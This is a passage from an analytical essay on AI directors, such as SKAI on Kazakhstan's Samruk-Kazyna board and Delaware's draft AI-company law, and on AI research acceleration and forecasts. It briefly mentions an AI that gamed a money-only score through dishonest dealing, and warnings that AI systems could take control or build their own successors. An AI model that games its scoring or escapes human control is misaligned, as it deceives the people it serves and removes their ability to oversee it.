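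Birchall reports the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The fund's own account, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), describes no vote by anyone. It describes SKAI providing useful information that could have been produced with a spreadsheet. After the prime minister, who chairs the board, raised the fund's support for domestic producers, SKAI reported that purchases from them had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge.

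A press release may leave votes out, so this doesn't disprove the chief executive's claim. The minutes could settle it, because Article 58 of the company law requires them to record how each director voted on each question.

Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that SKAI's appointment breaches national law. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) reports the fund's defence, which is that a special law has its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Unicase replies that this law determines only who chooses the directors, so the rule that directors must be natural persons should still apply. Kazakh law also forbids directors to delegate their work. People upload SKAI's documents, set up its part in meetings and would have to sign any postal ballot for it, so a court might decide that they were doing a director's job on its behalf.

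This could matter in a close vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI. All eight might vote on a large bond issue, with four people in favour and three people and SKAI against. On the regulator's view, four of the seven lawful directors would have approved it. On the fund's view, the vote would be tied four to four, and the bond issue would fail unless the fund's charter gives the chairman a deciding vote.

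In practice, few people could challenge a decision that SKAI took part in. Article 58 lets a shareholder sue if the decision infringes its rights, but the only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. A director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision could also sue. Unicase still advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court cancels such a decision. SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. When a new member joined in the spring of 2026, the stock exchange, KASE, announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board now had "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

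### Simulated chief executives

Researchers can learn little about whether an AI makes good decisions from its appointment to a real board, because nobody knows what the board would have done without it. In a simulation, they can give people and models the same company and compare the results.

In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o run a simulated car maker and compared it with students and business executives. The players made strategic decisions in each round, and tried to increase the company's market value for as long as they could before a virtual board fired them. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the board fired it sooner than it fired the best students. GPT-4o had pushed hard for growth and profit while conditions were good, then coped badly with sudden shocks such as the pandemic.

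GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might handle the shocks much better. The scoring is a more lasting problem, because a score that counts only money can reward dishonest dealing, as in the vending-machine contest described earlier. A court could hold such dealing against a real director even if it made the company money.

Bana and Julka describe a study that used AI in real executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein. The AI was most useful for interrupting habits of thought and slowing the discussion, so that the executives considered options they would otherwise have missed. Its usefulness depended heavily on people questioning its suggestions. This supports using AI as an adviser. Because the executives still made the decisions, the study couldn't show how well the AI would have decided alone.

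The ferry company's purchase of its rival depends on several things that are hard to simulate. The rival's owner may need to sell by Christmas because he is ill, and may admit this only to a director he has known for twenty years. He might refuse to confide in a machine that records every word, although some sellers might trust one more than they would trust a competitor. The price then depends on negotiation, in which each side reacts to the other. Researchers can make models negotiate with each other, but the models don't risk losing a family business, as the owner does.

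Time is even harder to simulate. Four years after the purchase, the best captains may have left because the two crews never got on. A simulation can cover those four years in a second, but only by applying its designers' assumptions about what happens in them. A model that scores well has learned to succeed under those assumptions, which may not match how real captains and crews behave.

### If an AI's decisions were better

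An AI director currently faces three barriers: doubts about its ability, the lack of anyone to hold accountable, and the rule that directors must be natural persons. Better decisions would remove the first directly, but proving that they were better would be slow. Suppose acquisitions succeed 50% of the time when people choose them and 60% of the time when an AI does. A trial would need about 390 acquisitions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and researchers would have to follow each one for years. Few boards would let random assignment determine whether people or an AI made their biggest decision. Large investors could instead compare companies that had chosen AI with those that hadn't, but the two groups might differ in many other ways.

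The legal barrier is probably the easiest to remove, since legislatures can change statutes. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, has drafted a bill that would avoid the natural-person rule by creating companies with no board. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an "Artificial Intelligence Company" would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The state would allow these companies only in a supervised 30-month trial, and applicants would have to swear they could shut their agent down. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", so a person would still decide what the business is for.

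*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported in November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. The bill would also exempt many of the companies' records from freedom-of-information requests, making it harder for outsiders to learn from the trial. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

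Accountability is a harder problem than changing the statute. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law". Punishment works partly because people fear it. A director who could lose her savings, her reputation and her right to sit on other boards has good reasons to read the accounts. An AI has none of these to lose. Its owner can switch it off after a disaster, but that is closer to a repair than a punishment unless the prospect of being switched off makes the AI behave better beforehand.

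Business already spreads liability well beyond the person at fault. A company can't go to prison, but it can legally own property, sign contracts and be made to pay damages. Companies commonly buy insurance that covers their directors' legal costs and many of the claims against them. In 2014 the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed letting companies hire a firm to provide their board services, much as they hire auditors. If such a firm used AI to make its decisions, shareholders could still sue a business with money and a reputation to lose.

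Delaware's draft applies similar reasoning. Its Secretary of State and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is working with the state on the plan, argued in Fortune (2026) that giving an AI a legal identity creates a clear target for responsibility and damages. The draft requires each company to hold a minimum amount of capital. Courts would presume that the agent knew any fact it held or could work out, and that it intended any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. The owner would lose its protection from the company's debts if it provided too little capital or used the company for fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*.

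These arrangements could compensate victims and would give owners and developers a reason to test an agent before using it. But some penalties, such as prison or a ban on serving as a director, have no equivalent for an AI. If an agent committed a fraud that its owner did not want and could not have foreseen, there might be nobody to convict. Critics also doubt whether owners deserve the protection. Jenkins (2026) asked why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, from liability.

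Insurance would work less well if many companies used the same model. An insurer that covers 1,000 boards, each with a 1% chance of a costly failure in a given year, can expect about ten claims a year if the failures are unrelated. If all 1,000 rely on one AI and it misreads a new tax law, nearly all of them could claim at once. Human boards copy each other too, but they rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

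None of these problems seems impossible to solve, so if AI decisions were clearly better, some legislatures would probably allow AI directors within years, at first for small companies with a single owner. Elsewhere, people would keep their seats and follow the AI's advice more and more closely. But Davison (2026) reports in *AI in the boardroom* that directors in South Africa who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule. Yet Freshfields argues that where AI becomes standard in an industry, failing to use it could itself be a breach of duty. A ferry director who overruled the AI and approved the purchase might have to justify that decision in court four years later.

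## Whether the pace of progress will hold

The best public models complete 27-hour software tasks about half the time. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long, so reaching year-long tasks would take 6.2 more doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, that would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take 43 months, until mid-2030.

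This calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that 50% success is enough, and that performance on METR's tasks carries over to real work. The table uses Ord's constant-risk model to show what happens if an employer wants a higher success rate.

| Success rate on year-long tasks | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
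| 80% | 7.8 | 28 | 55 |
| 99% | 12.3 | 44 | 86 |

The date could also be later if AI systems do worse at real work than on tests. OpenAI's workplace figures implied a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year in about four years. An error in METR's starting figure matters less, since a true horizon of 12 hours instead of 27 would delay the date by about four months.

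Even if all the assumptions hold, the calculation covers only one of the three test cases, the long project on a computer. It covers only part of that project, because METR's staff choose the goal and the scoring in advance. It doesn't cover the other two cases, building a power station and the work of surgeons and directors.

The calculation could also be too pessimistic about software. Cotra mentions a METR colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need. By that measure, if ten people could finish a year's work in five weeks, or 200 hours, the job might be only about three doublings away. Agents have already written a C compiler, a very precisely specified job that would take a person weeks or months.

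The doubling time has also changed before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Assuming a constant rate would have underestimated progress, but these changes also give little reason to expect the doubling time to stay at 110 days.

### METR's study of Anthropic

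The best evidence on whether AI is now speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. They estimated a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks in the past year, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

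Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also exaggerate the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Not everyone on the METR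 team agreed on the twofold figure.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

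Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible reason, but the company's public statements had also been less revealing than its private ones. In a public document in August, it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from a private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

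The study also helps explain why Naam, writing in September, saw no signs of runaway acceleration. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could support Naam's reading, with a single jump in the spring. The case for a lasting change depends on models Anthropic had not released.

### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

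A twofold speed-up might be the start of a loop in which better AI does better research and so produces better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping. She uses a simple economic model in which

R = √(L × C)

where R is the rate at which researchers improve their methods, L is the amount of research labour and C is the computing power for experiments. If C stays fixed, doubling R takes four times the labour. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. That takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easiest discoveries go first, Cotra raises her estimate to about ten.

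Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits. But the figure comes from emoji reactions in an informal Slack poll, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The loop could weaken because, by the same formula, another tenfold increase in labour would speed up the improvement of methods only 3.2 times unless computing power grew too. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that a faster team still has to wait for computer time, electricity and clean data. In the strictest kind of bottleneck, which Kwa discusses for programming, labour and the other inputs can't replace each other at all. For example, if a researcher spends half their time on work other than code, instant coding could at most double their output.

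Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the study rules out the strictest bottlenecks, since progress doubled without faster growth in computing power. Milder ones could still appear later. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which would otherwise be strong evidence against the pessimists.

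The time each round takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training each new model takes at least two months, this kind of growth is impossible, though AI could still improve extremely fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the AI Futures Project added the need for training to its own forecasting model in August, which reduced the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

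A working method of continual learning could speed up progress without such a loop. An agent that learned from every invoice or building schedule would keep improving between releases, and developers would need to collect less data for it. Nobody can predict when such a method will arrive, because there is no trend to extrapolate. It could come next year from one good idea, or not for a decade.

### What could slow progress down

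Part of the recent speed may come from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies can make only once. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training a model, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure does not show this slowdown yet, though a trend fitted to many models could hide a recent one.

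Training on longer tasks would cost more and take longer. If one attempt at a one-hour task costs a dollar and the cost rises in proportion to length, an attempt at a year-long task, or about 2,000 working hours, costs $2,000, and a million attempts cost $2 billion. An agent working ten times as fast as a person would have to run continuously for more than eight days before it received a score. Developers can avoid some of this cost and delay by training on shorter pieces of the work, if those pieces also require the skills needed to manage a whole project.

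The money available to AI companies has so far grown quickly enough to pay for more computing power. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Eightfold growth can't continue for long, because three years of it would multiply revenue by 512. After 2030, continued growth in computing power would cost trillions of dollars, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and chip production and power station construction would have to keep up. Naam argues that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress.

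People could also decide to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, goes further and wants a pause until alignment and security are much improved, because he thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards collective action by companies or governments as possible. A company that paused alone might do little more than lose its lead, so the effect on the overall pace would depend on how many others joined.

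### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but the best models were still at about five hours in January 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

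In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. By March this looked much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The best public models are now at 27 hours, so her first forecast looks better than the revised one, though METR's new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind.

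The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a leading coding test by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annual revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. If progress from April 2025 onwards runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, events that the scenario placed in December 2027 would happen in late 2028.

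On the speed of AI research, however, reality seems to be ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it is five months ahead if METR's estimate is right. Both results can be right, since the first mostly concerns the public models of 2025 and the second concerns one company's internal research a year later.

The forecasts have also moved a lot. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project reported, and in August he moved it again, to November 2027. He was right to respond to evidence, but his forecast could easily change again, since it moved by two years in eight months.

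The link between models' time horizons and the speed of research is also hard to predict. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that AI would double the speed of research inside companies once models had horizons of about six months. Anthropic may have already doubled its research speed while public models had horizons of only 27 hours.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters are predicting different things. Lifland and colleagues focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in Import AI (2026) when an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with nobody involved.

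| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% for 2027, but surprising if nothing comes close by the end of 2028 |
| Clark, in Import AI | AI that builds its own successor | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
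| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel, according to Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Naam | Sudden explosion to superintelligence | No sign of one soon |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, but several of the methods start from METR's study or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.3 instead of 2, most of the early dates become much less likely.

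Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow change could be right even if the earliest date in the table is correct. Mowshowitz separates the time until AI has an ability from the time until that ability affects the physical world, and people disagree about the second at least as much as the first.

### Why other work need not speed up as much

The limit that Narayanan described for programming applies to any job that AI speeds up only in part. If AI makes a share s of the job a times as fast, the whole job becomes

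1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

times as fast. Where AI can do 90% of the work ten times as fast, as it might in some software projects, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. Where it can do only 20%, the gain is 1.2 times, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.25.

AI research is unusually easy to speed up because the experiments run on computers and a single company can control most of the process. Robotics companies still have to record movements and build machines, and drug trials have to follow patients for years. Legislatures can pass a law in days during a crisis, but a law on AI directors would usually need agreement among people whose interests conflict, and drafting it faster wouldn't help them agree.

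These shares can change. A very capable AI would probably work on the slowest steps first, since speeding those up would save the most time. But it would have to show that its shortcuts worked, and for a new drug or a surgical robot that again means waiting for results in patients.

AI progress depends partly on the slower work of physical construction. If a large data centre takes two or three years to build, most of the computing power available for experiments in 2028 will come from sites where construction has already begun.
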